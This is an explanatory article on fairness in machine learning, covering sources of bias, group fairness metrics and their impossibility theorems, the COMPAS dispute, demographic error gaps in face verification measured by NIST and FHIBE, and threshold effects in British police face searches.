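# Fairness failures in vision, language and recommendation models, and the metrics that detect them

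## Where unfairness comes from and how it is measured

Machine-learning fairness is the study of whether systems that learn from data work equally well, and with equally acceptable results, for different groups of people, such as women and men or speakers of different dialects. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) trace the question of fairness to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they could not all hold at once. The argument resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend.

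Fairness is measured differently in vision, language and recommendation models because their outputs differ. A vision model labels an image (a chest X-ray with or without disease), matches it to another image (two photographs of one face), or generates a new one from a description. A language model writes text or classifies it, for instance as abusive or harmless. A recommender ranks items, such as songs or job advertisements, for a person. Researchers can measure error rates for labels and matches, but not for a generated picture of "a doctor", which has no correct answer to compare it with. In rankings, the harm usually comes from an item's position, so researchers measure exposure, the expected attention that a position brings.

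### Sources of unfairness

The usual diagnosis, "the data is biased", is too vague to act on. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, illustrate this with two imagined colleagues. A medical researcher finds that her heart-attack model misses more cases in women than in men. She retrains it with additional records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves for women. Her co-worker finds that his hiring model rarely rates women as suitable. He adds many more women to the data but sees no change, because the model learns from human assessors' ratings and the new examples were rated in the same way as the old ones.

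The medical researcher's problem was **underrepresentation**, which means the training data has too few examples of a group, or examples that are too alike, for the model to learn it as well as others. ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled pictures used to train many vision models, has this problem. About 45% of its images come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a classifier trained on it is worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in pictures from Pakistan or India. Proportional sampling does not fix underrepresentation. If pregnant patients make up 5% of the adults a medical model serves, they also make up 5% of a proportional sample, and the model still has few examples of them to learn from.

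**Corpus bias** means stereotypes, omissions and skewed associations in the text or images a model learns from. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers many language systems use to represent word meanings, place "nurse" near words for women and "engineer" near words for men. Training on ten times as much text from the same sources would presumably produce the same associations. Accurate data can also be biased in this sense. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out that women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, and ask whether an image search for "CEO" should match that figure. Accuracy cannot settle this question, because the objection is to the state of the world that the data record.

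A **feedback loop** is a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data on which it next trains. In *Bias in AI systems*, Ahmad, Vallès and Idaghdour (2026) describe a lending example in which a scoring model turns down applicants from a marginalised group, who then cannot build the credit history that would have raised their next score. In the review's mathematical model, a small disparity grows only if one pass through the loop enlarges it, and otherwise it dies away. Finding a loop is therefore weak evidence of a growing gap unless the gap has been measured over several rounds.

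**Deployment mismatch** is the use of a model on people, inputs, settings or decisions that differ from those its makers built and tested it for. For example, courts have used scores designed to predict future crime to help decide the length of a sentence. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating AI harms, adds a common variant, in which a tool that assists a person comes to act alone. Deployment mismatch can overlap with underrepresentation. Suresh and Guttag classify a model built on Boston data and used in Indianapolis as poor representation, but it fits deployment mismatch equally well, since the model may work well in Boston.

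The hiring example belongs to a further category, **label bias**, in which the recorded "truth" is itself skewed. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used algorithm that selected patients for extra help by predicting their health-care costs rather than their illness. Because the health system spends less on Black patients, they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

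Label bias is the hardest of these to detect, because it distorts the data used to evaluate the model as well as the model itself. An auditor who checks the cost predictions against actual costs may find nothing wrong. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a similar problem in hiring, in which Sariola and colleagues resampled the data until traditional measures showed parity, but still found a disparity of about 10% when they measured with data from audit studies.

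Other researchers classify the sources of unfairness differently. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias in computer systems into preexisting, technical and emergent kinds in 1996, and Suresh and Guttag later listed seven sources of harm. They stress that the categories can overlap in one system. The division used here is useful in practice because more examples of the group can fix underrepresentation but do very little for a skewed label.

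### The metrics

Most group metrics are calculated from four counts. For a model that flags people as having some property, these are the correct flags (TP), wrong flags (FP), misses (FN) and correct non-flags (TN), which add up to the n people in the group. Many models give each person a score and flag everyone above a threshold, so the counts depend on the threshold.

| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
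| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / n, if a flag brings the favourable outcome |
| Demographic parity | selection rate of A = selection rate of B |
| Impact ratio | selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) |
| Equalized odds | FPR of A = FPR of B, and FNR of A = FNR of B |
| Precision (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) |
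| Calibration | probability of the outcome at score s in A = the same in B, for every s |
| Worst-group error | the highest (FP + FN) / n of any group |
| Counterfactual test | output for an input with signal a − output for the same input with signal b |

Demographic parity is the simplest group comparison and the most disputed. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed replacing it with equalized odds for two reasons. First, a lender can satisfy parity by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. This can happen without ill will when the lender has little data on the second group. Second, parity rules out a perfect predictor whenever the groups repay at different rates, while equalized odds always permits one. They also proposed a weaker version, equal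 opportunity, which requires only that people who merit the good outcome have the same chance of getting it in each group.

Parity still has the advantage of not using the label. If past managers' ratings are skewed, they distort error rates computed from them, but not the measurement of selection rates. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers parity well suited to employment and admissions, where law or policy may call for proportional selection, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending.

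Worst-group error reveals failures that an average can hide. Suppose a medical model errs on 30% of pregnant patients and 2% of everyone else. If pregnant patients make up 5% of the total, the average error is only 3.4%, while the worst-group error is 30%.

The counterfactual test compares two versions of one input, while the other tests compare two groups of people. An auditor changes only a name or a pronoun and checks whether the output changes. The test requires no labels, so it also works on generated text. Its weakness is that other details also reveal group membership. Ahmad and colleagues list postcode, employment history and income as features from which a credit model can infer race, and swapping the name changes none of them. For the same reason, deleting the race or gender column does little to make a model fair.

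A large gap on any group metric does not show what caused it. Hardt and colleagues prove that measures computed only from group, outcome and prediction cannot distinguish between certain causal structures that produce the same statistics, even where people would judge one fair and another unfair. If a model misses more cases in women, the cause could be scarce data or a hospital whose patients differ from the training set, and the false negative rate would be the same either way. Distinguishing between these causes requires other evidence, such as the results of retraining with more examples.

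### Why the metrics disagree

In a hypothetical example, a model classifies two groups of 1,000 people each. In group A, 50% are positive, meaning they truly have the property the model looks for, and in group B 20% are. The model flags 80% of the positives in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 500 | 200 |
| Flags | 500 | 200 |
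| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Positives among the unflagged | 20% | 5% |
| Overall error | 20% | 8% |

Suppose a flag means a job interview, and a positive is someone who would do the job well. The two groups' selection rates are 50% and 20%, so the impact ratio is 0.4, well below the four-fifths used as a warning line in US employment law. The employer can reply that a good candidate has the same 80% chance of an interview in either group.

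Suppose the same counts describe detention before trial, where a flag means detention and a positive is someone who would reoffend. Among people who would not reoffend, the court detains 20% in group A and 5% in group B. The favourable outcome is now release, so the selection rates become 50% for group A and 80% for group B. The impact ratio is 0.625, and group A is now the disadvantaged group.

The gap in false positive rates follows from the arithmetic. Write p for the base rate, the share of positives in a group. The model makes n × p × (1 − FNR) correct flags. Precision fixes how many wrong flags come with each correct one, namely (1 − PPV) / PPV, here one for every four. Dividing the wrong flags by the n × (1 − p) negatives gives the equation at the centre of Chouldechova's paper:

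FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. When precision and the false negative rate are equal across groups, the false positive rate must differ if p does. Chouldechova therefore concludes that precision, false positive rates and false negative rates cannot all be equal across groups if the base rates differ and the predictor is imperfect. Strictly, "imperfect" here means that the model makes some wrong flags and finds some positives. At 100% precision, the false positive rate is zero whatever p is, so the conflict disappears.

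This happened with COMPAS. ProPublica, a news organisation, found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to carry a high-risk label. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, supports both claims. The score is approximately calibrated, and its precision is about equal for the two groups at cutoffs of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, but its error rates differ between them across the range of cutoffs. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black and 39% for white defendants, so some imbalance was unavoidable.

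But the theorem takes those base rates as given. As Suresh and Guttag note, reoffending is measured by rearrest, and police arrest more people in heavily policed minority communities. Some of the gap between 51% and 39% may therefore be label bias, and the equation doesn't measure how much.

Equal precision is also less than calibration. In the example, someone the model leaves unflagged has a 20% chance of being positive in group A and 5% in group B, so a "no" means different things in the two groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the corresponding result for full scores. They ask for three properties:

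- calibration within each group, in the strict sense that of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% are positive;
- the same average score for positives in both groups;
- the same average score for negatives in both groups.

A score can be calibrated in both groups, and have the same average for positives and the same average for negatives across groups, only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, p. If positives average x and negatives average y in both groups, then p = p·x + (1 − p)·y in each group. When the base rates differ, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives x − y = 1. Scores run from 0 to 1, so every positive must score 1 and every negative 0, which is perfect prediction.

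Demographic parity is also hard to combine with equal error rates. The share of a group that a model flags is p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If both error rates are equal across groups but the base rates differ, these shares can match only when 1 − FNR equals FPR, meaning the model is as likely to flag a negative as a positive. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) states that meeting both criteria then amounts to random selection.

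A developer can still choose which criterion to satisfy, and Hardt and colleagues show how to reach equalized odds after training by setting a separate threshold for each group, with some randomness where necessary. In the example, raising group B's false positive rate to 20% while still finding 80% of its positives increases the number of wrong flags from 40 to 160. Precision in B falls to 50%, and nobody in group A is better off. Lowering A's rate instead would mean missing more of A's positives, unless the model improves. Which of these outcomes is tolerable depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most in a screening test that triggers a second look, while wrongful flags may matter most in a detention decision.

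Researchers disagree about how much all this matters in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that hardly anyone needs exact equality, and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable depending on the setting. Allowing a small margin, they find, analytically and on five real datasets, many models that nearly equalise precision and both error rates despite moderate differences in base rates. Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction, but this still allows some difference in base rates. For example, a fairly accurate model might have a 20% false negative rate and a 10% false positive rate in both groups. If the base rates are 50% and 40%, its precision is 89% and 84%, which many users would accept. If they are 50% and 20%,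 its precision is 89% and 67%. The objection is therefore a good one when base rates differ mildly, but weaker when they differ more.

Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy every criterion on a finite list and still show a difference on some other criterion, even when base rates are equal. There may be no moral reason to care about that other criterion, which makes the theorem less alarming. The theorem is still a reason to doubt definitions like that of Ahmad and colleagues, who call a system biased if at least one widely accepted metric shows a disparity. Under that definition, every imperfect predictor, however carefully built, is biased when the groups' base rates differ.

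### Allocation and representation

Nearly all of these metrics concern decisions, which account for only part of the harm. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds an opportunity or resource from a group, such as a loan, an interview or a place in a treatment programme. A harm of representation occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes a group, whether or not anyone loses an opportunity or resource. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, drew this distinction in a 2017 keynote that Gizmodo reported. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when users search for African American names. If a lender sees the advertisements and refuses a loan because of them, that is a harm of allocation. Even if no lender sees them, associating those names with crime is a harm of representation.

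Measuring the second kind is harder because someone has to choose what a fair portrayal would be. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI*, suggest that a generative system may count as fair with regard to gender if it produces male and female samples with equal probability, which amounts to demographic parity for images. Another possible baseline is the actual gender composition of an occupation, which differed from an equal split by 45 percentage points for chief executives in 2018. Images with equal numbers of women and men can also still be demeaning, for example if all the women are shown as assistants.

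A common summary of the field attributes unfairness to missing data in vision models, the training corpus in language models, and feedback loops in recommendation models. Parts of this summary appear in the literature. Suresh and Guttag say that problems in image recognition often come from training sets and benchmarks that do not cover the full range of images. Ahmad and colleagues trace bias in face recognition to unbalanced data and bias in large language models to text from the web. The explanation for recommendation models seems plausible, since they commonly learn from clicks on items that earlier recommendations showed people.

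The explanations in this summary can be tested. If a vision model is unfair because it lacks data on one group, adding pictures of that group should narrow the gap between groups. A gap that appears only when the model is used in a new hospital suggests a deployment mismatch instead. If a language model's bias comes from its corpus, its associations should match those in the text, whereas a moderation filter that learned from annotators' skewed judgements has a label problem. If a feedback loop causes a recommender's unfairness, the gap should widen with each round of retraining, so a gap already present at the first round needs another explanation.

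## Face verification: groups missing from the training data

Face software is the standard example of a system that fails people who are missing from its training data. Buolamwini and Gebru made the example famous in *Gender Shades* (2018), where they tested three commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess whether a face is male or female.

Buolamwini and Gebru began with two collections of photographs used to test face software, and labelled each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology. People with lighter skin (types I to III) made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government collection meant to be geographically diverse, and 86.2% of Adience, a collection for testing gender classifiers. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were darker-skinned women, so a program could fail on most of them and still score well. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore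 built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of it.

| Share misclassified | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
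| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Average error rates hide the failure, and breaking them down by skin type alone still hides part of it. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, and almost all of those it misclassified were women. Poor photographs from some of the African parliaments could have explained part of the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and high-resolution. There, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else.

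The study did not test whether the training data lacked darker-skinned women, although people often cite its results as proof. The explanation is plausible, but the skewed collections were test sets, and the companies did not disclose what they had trained on. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest only that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rarer in the training data.

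The programs also classified gender rather than matching identities. A gender classifier assigns a single photograph to one of two built-in categories, while a face recognition system compares photographs, usually of people who were not in its training data. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) object that critics had widely used studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, and they set out to measure the gaps in recognition directly.

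### How verification works

One-to-one verification asks whether two photographs show the same person, for instance a traveller at a border gate and the portrait in the passport. It has four steps:

1. The software finds the face in each photograph.
2. A neural network converts each face into a list of numbers. Its developers have trained it on photographs of known people, so that two pictures of one person give similar lists and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones.
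3. The software compares the two lists and produces a similarity score.
4. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match.

A false match occurs when photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two photographs of the same person score below it. The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) are therefore the false positive and false negative rates of verification. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

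After a false non-match, the user usually has to try again to unlock a phone or pass a gate. A false match lets an impostor in, and the person harmed is often the owner of the phone or account, who may not be present.

False non-matches depend heavily on photography, because anything that makes two pictures of one person look different lowers their score. According to *FRTE Demographics*, the page where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its results by group, dim lighting underexposes dark skin, strong lighting overexposes fair skin, and a camera at a fixed height catches very tall or very short people at an angle. Grother and colleagues at NIST found that Black and white people had the lowest false non-match rates in US mugshots, which police take with a standardised set-up. In hurried border-crossing photographs, however, people born in Africa and the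 Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The comparison is imperfect because the two populations differ, but it suggests that much of this gap comes from the camera and the setting, which would make it closer to deployment mismatch than to underrepresentation.

Better cameras do much less to prevent false matches, which happen when the network gives two strangers similar lists of numbers. This can happen even with flawless portraits. If the network's training data included few East African faces, it may not have learned the details that distinguish them, and pairs of East African strangers will then get higher similarity scores than pairs of Polish strangers. A system that uses one threshold for everyone will wrongly match more of the East African pairs. NIST names underrepresentation in training data as a possible cause of this shift in scores.

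Testing each group at its own threshold can hide this problem. Suppose that at the threshold in use, the false match rate is 0.001% in one group and 0.1% in another. To make the comparison fair, a researcher might raise the second group's threshold until both rates are 0.001%, and then compare false non-matches. The results would no longer show the hundredfold gap in false matches, even though real systems almost never set separate thresholds by group. Grother and colleagues say that most academic studies had made this mistake, and recommend reporting both error rates for every group at one fixed threshold.

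### What NIST found

For the 2019 report, Grother and colleagues ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. False match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

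In the good-quality application photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians. Women had more false matches than men in every dataset, though sex made less difference than race. Children and elderly people had more false matches than middle-aged adults.

A number of algorithms developed in China were an exception, with low false match rates for East Asian faces. Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of bias in facial biometrics* suggests that more diverse training data can help, based on the smaller gaps in algorithms developed in Asia. This is probably the best evidence in the NIST results that underrepresentation contributes to the gaps, since developers in China presumably train on more Chinese faces. But the evidence is indirect, because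 commercial developers rarely disclose their training sets and their algorithms may differ in other ways.

Newer algorithms make far fewer errors than those of 2019. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 overview from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations of cooperative users, but that the differences between groups remain.

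### Summarising the gaps

NIST continues to test new algorithms, and its tables summarize the gaps between many groups in a few numbers. The simplest is the worst-to-best ratio, which is the highest group error rate divided by the lowest. If three groups have false match rates of 3, 30 and 300 in a million, the ratio is 300 / 3, or 100.

A second measure divides the worst rate by the geometric mean of all the rates. With three groups, the geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

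∛(3 × 30 × 300) = ∛27,000 = 30

The result is 300 / 30, or 10, where 1 would mean parity. NIST also lists the worst rate divided by the ordinary average, but a very high rate raises that average. Here the average is 111, so the ratio is only 2.7, and with three groups it can never exceed 3. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, divides the average difference between groups by the average rate. It is zero when all groups have the same rate.

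These measures can get worse even when no group's error rate rises. If the best group's false match rate fell from 3 to 1.5 in a million and the others stayed the same, the ratio of the worst rate to the best would double to 200, and the ratio of the worst rate to the geometric mean would rise from 10 to 12.6. If the best group had no false matches, neither ratio could be calculated. *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) notes that researchers had hardly checked two other proposed summary measures against real error rates. Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, reports on research that finds no single metric reliable.

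In 2022 NIST favoured a measure that divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, almost all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 on this measure for false non-matches, but from slightly over 6 to over 300 for false matches. The developer Corsight scored 1.01 for false non-matches and 20.63 for false matches. Corsight also announced that its false match rates were equal for Black and white people, among both men and women. These results can both be true because the comparison of Black and white people does not cover people from other regions or differences between age groups.

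The two columns of scores are not quite comparable either. In its current tables, NIST takes the worst false match rate from 50 groups (every combination of five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes), but the worst false non-match rate from regions alone. The maximum of 50 rates tends to be more extreme than the maximum of a few, so the difference in grouping probably exaggerates the contrast, though it is unlikely to account for a score of 300.

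Developers prefer to advertise false non-match rates, which differ less between groups than false match rates do. In *Benchmarked performance for your peace of mind*, Paravision reports a false non-match rate below 0.65% for every demographic group in NIST's June 2023 test, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. An algorithm with low false non-match rates in every group can still have large gaps in false match rates. Paravision also claims that its highest false match rate for any group is lower than any other developer's. It remains among the most accurate developers overall, along with QazSmartVision, STCon, Viante, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The leaders have changed, but Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that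 gaps between demographic groups persist in the September 2026 results.

### Large ratios of small rates

False match rates can differ a hundredfold between groups and still be very low for both. In the example above, the worst group's rate is 0.03% and the best group's is 0.0003%, a difference of less than 0.03 percentage points. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* reports that in NIST's tests, false positive rates are often more than 100 times higher for one group than another, while absolute differences in performance are often below 1%.

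A false match rate of 1% is a lenient standard for a security system. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* uses it to defend the technology, saying that in the 2019 data, outside Somalia, nearly all comparisons between countries gave false match rates below 1%. NIST sets the threshold for its false match table to give an overall rate of 0.003%. A group with a rate of 0.9% would have 300 times that rate, and about one impostor in 110 would get through.

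Which number matters depends on how many comparisons of each kind a system makes. If a thief tries one stolen phone, a risk of 3 in 10,000 is small for any owner. But a payment service that faces a million impostor attempts on each group's accounts would let through 3 in the best group and 300 in the worst, and the ratio describes that harm well. The ratio is also useful for searches of a large database, which can compare one face with millions of others.

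Border gates are different because almost everyone who uses them is who they claim to be. Suppose the false non-match rate is 1% for one group and 2% for another, and 100,000 travellers from each group use the gates. The gates wrongly stop about 1,000 people in the first group and 2,000 in the second. That difference of 1,000 people is larger than the 297 additional impostors admitted in the payment example, even though the ratio between the two groups' error rates is only 2.

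### Does balancing the training data help?

In *How Does Gender Balance in Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) found that balancing the number of men and women in the training data did not make face matchers equally accurate for both. They were testing whether underrepresentation causes the accuracy gap between the sexes. They trained 42 matchers, one for each combination of two training sets, three loss functions (the formulas that score a network's mistakes during training) and seven proportions of men to women.

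The results for race give the explanation more support, but they don't favour balanced datasets. Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, found that networks were less biased after training on only African faces than after training on a racially balanced set. Sets with a surplus of African faces also produced more equitable networks. The composition of the data therefore matters, but equal numbers may be the wrong target, since a network may need more examples of one group than of another to do equally well on both. A smaller gap can also come from worse performance on the group the network used to recognise best, so it is not always an improvement.

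Balancing the training data is also difficult. The Federation of American Scientists points out that Black people in the United States may have a different distribution of traits from Black people in East Africa, and that researchers do not know which aspects of appearance cause the differences in performance. A training set with equal numbers of Black and white faces can therefore still be unbalanced in the traits that make faces hard to verify.

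Hair seems to contribute to the accuracy gap between women and men. In *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2023), Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues chose test photographs in which hair covered the face to a similar extent in women and men. Most of the gap disappeared, without any change to the training data. This is strong evidence that a simple shortage of women in the training data is not the main cause.

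### FHIBE

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues at Sony AI, *Nature*, 2025) describes FHIBE, a test collection of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Most earlier collections took images from the web without the consent of the people shown, and their makers often guessed race and gender from the pictures. The people in FHIBE gave consent, were paid and can withdraw their images at any time. They also reported their own pronouns, ancestry and age, along with details such as hairstyle. Africa supplies 44.7% of FHIBE's images, compared with less than 3% in several widely used collections.

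Xiang and colleagues tested three existing verification models, ArcFace, CurricularFace and FaceNet. All three were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and the researchers traced this to greater variation in hairstyle within that group. They suggest that developers make models robust to changes in hairstyle instead of collecting more pictures of women.

The finding fits the earlier work on hair, though the mechanism may differ, since one study is about how much of the face hair covers and the other is about how much hairstyles vary. Neither study entirely rules out underrepresentation, because a network that has seen many women, each with only one hairstyle, could still fail when a woman changes hers. Retraining on more varied pictures of the same women would test this. Gwilliam and colleagues found that adding images of people already in a training set, instead of new people,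 could improve accuracy across racial groups, which hints that such retraining might work.

In tests on FHIBE, the pattern also depended on the task and the model. Across eight vision tasks, older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry were more often among the groups with the worst results. But in face detection, the first step of verification, models did better for "she/her" than for "he/him" subjects. For a detector called RetinaFace, this was partly because it had trouble with bald heads. RetinaFace did worst on men of African ancestry with type II skin, while another detector, MTCNN, did worst on men of European ancestry with type IV skin.

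Which group a model does better on can depend on the test photographs. When detecting whole people, models did better on darker skin in FHIBE but on lighter skin in FACET, another test collection. For one detector, Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference by skin tone when they looked only at images that showed most of the body. A gap by skin tone can therefore partly reflect how people are standing or what is blocking the view.

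FHIBE is better suited to finding such explanations than to measuring rare false matches. A group of 50 people forms 1,225 pairs. With five photographs of each person, those pairs allow about 30,600 comparisons, in which a false match rate of 0.003% would produce about one false match. When Xiang and colleagues divide the collection by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together, the median group has only nine images. Measuring these rates still requires NIST's far larger government collections, although they lack FHIBE's detailed descriptions and standard of consent.

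Collecting training data to the same standard would be expensive. The photographs for FHIBE cost nearly $308,500, or $10.75 for each one gathered, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform added about $450,000. Sony's team discarded almost two-thirds of the photographs it had bought, including 3,848 that it suspected did not show the person who submitted them. Academic developers often train on MS-Celeb-1M, which has ten million images of public figures. At FHIBE's price per photograph, a set of that size would cost over $100 million before any checks.

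## British police face searches: the effect of the threshold

When police have a picture of an unknown suspect, they compare it with every photograph in a database. Engineers call this a one-to-many search and call the suspect's picture the probe. British forces search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, photographs of people they have detained. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the system, forces run around 25,000 searches a month, using probes from sources such as CCTV, doorbell cameras and social media.

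The software, made by Cognitec, scores each custody image for similarity to the probe and returns the images that score above a threshold. A trained operator looks through these candidates. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and is supposed to look for other evidence before acting.

The **false positive identification rate** (FPIR) is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns at least one candidate above the threshold. It is the false positive rate of a whole search, not of a single comparison. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is how often a search for someone who is in the database returns the right person.

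A false positive mostly endangers a stranger in the database, who may become a suspect because they look like the person in the probe image. The two usually belong to the same demographic group.

### Why small differences grow

Suppose the false match rate is f and comparisons are independent. A search of N images returns no false match only if all N comparisons come out right, so

FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N

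In a search of a database of a million images, a false match rate of 1 in 100 million gives a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of about 1%, and a false match rate of 1 in 10 million gives an FPIR of about 9.5%. Either false match rate would be negligible in one-to-one verification.

With 19 million images, the same two rates give FPIRs of 17% and 85%. The ratio between the groups falls from almost 10 to 5 because no group's FPIR can exceed 100%. The average number of false candidates per search is still ten times as high for the second group (1.9 against 0.19), so the FPIR can understate a disparity in a very large database.

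NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a way of deriving one-to-one false match rates from search results, but only for some algorithms. Others do not follow the simple model, so researchers have to measure their search errors directly.

The make-up of the database also affects the FPIR, since a group with more people in it offers more chances of a false match. In one of NIST's examples, the FPIR for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women, and the FPIR for West African women is about 19 times. But the database contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur mostly within a group and the simple model holds, the rate per comparison is roughly 60 times the Eastern European rate for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. The difference in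 FPIR between East Asian and West African women would then come almost entirely from how many of each are in the database.

### The National Physical Laboratory test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec software, and published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, most from agencies for actors and extras and the rest from the police cadets. The researchers searched for these people among about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. The volunteer was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in 3,914.

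With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. The table shows the results at five thresholds.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black men | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
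| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

Critics most often quote the figures from the 0.80 row. At that setting, 10,000 searches for people outside the database would produce a false candidate about 4 times if the people were white, 400 times if they were Asian and 550 times if they were Black. Nearly all the false positives for Black subjects came from searches for women, whose false positive rate was 9.9%, compared with 0.4% for men.

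Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 shrinks the ratio of Black to white false positive rates from about 140 to 4.4, but widens the difference between them from 5.5 to 39 percentage points. A force that reported only the ratio could therefore appear fairer after lowering its threshold, even though it would wrongly flag far more Black people.

The ratio of 140 is also very uncertain. The laboratory's standard error for white subjects is as large as their false positive rate, as one would expect if all the false positives came from a single volunteer. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the gap between white subjects and the others (p < 0.001).

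Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive in the test, but the software then found 97.9% of Asian subjects who were in the database, compared with 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. None of the five settings gives equalized odds. The setting closest to a compromise is 0.85, where the overall TPIR is only 1.6 points lower than at 0.80 and the overall FPIR falls from 2.7% to 0.2%.

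The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the variation between groups is not statistically significant, and at a threshold of 0.85 the variation in false positives was not significant. This is a weak standard, because with fewer volunteers, more systems would count as equitable. The false positive rate at 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and 0.0% for white women and white men.

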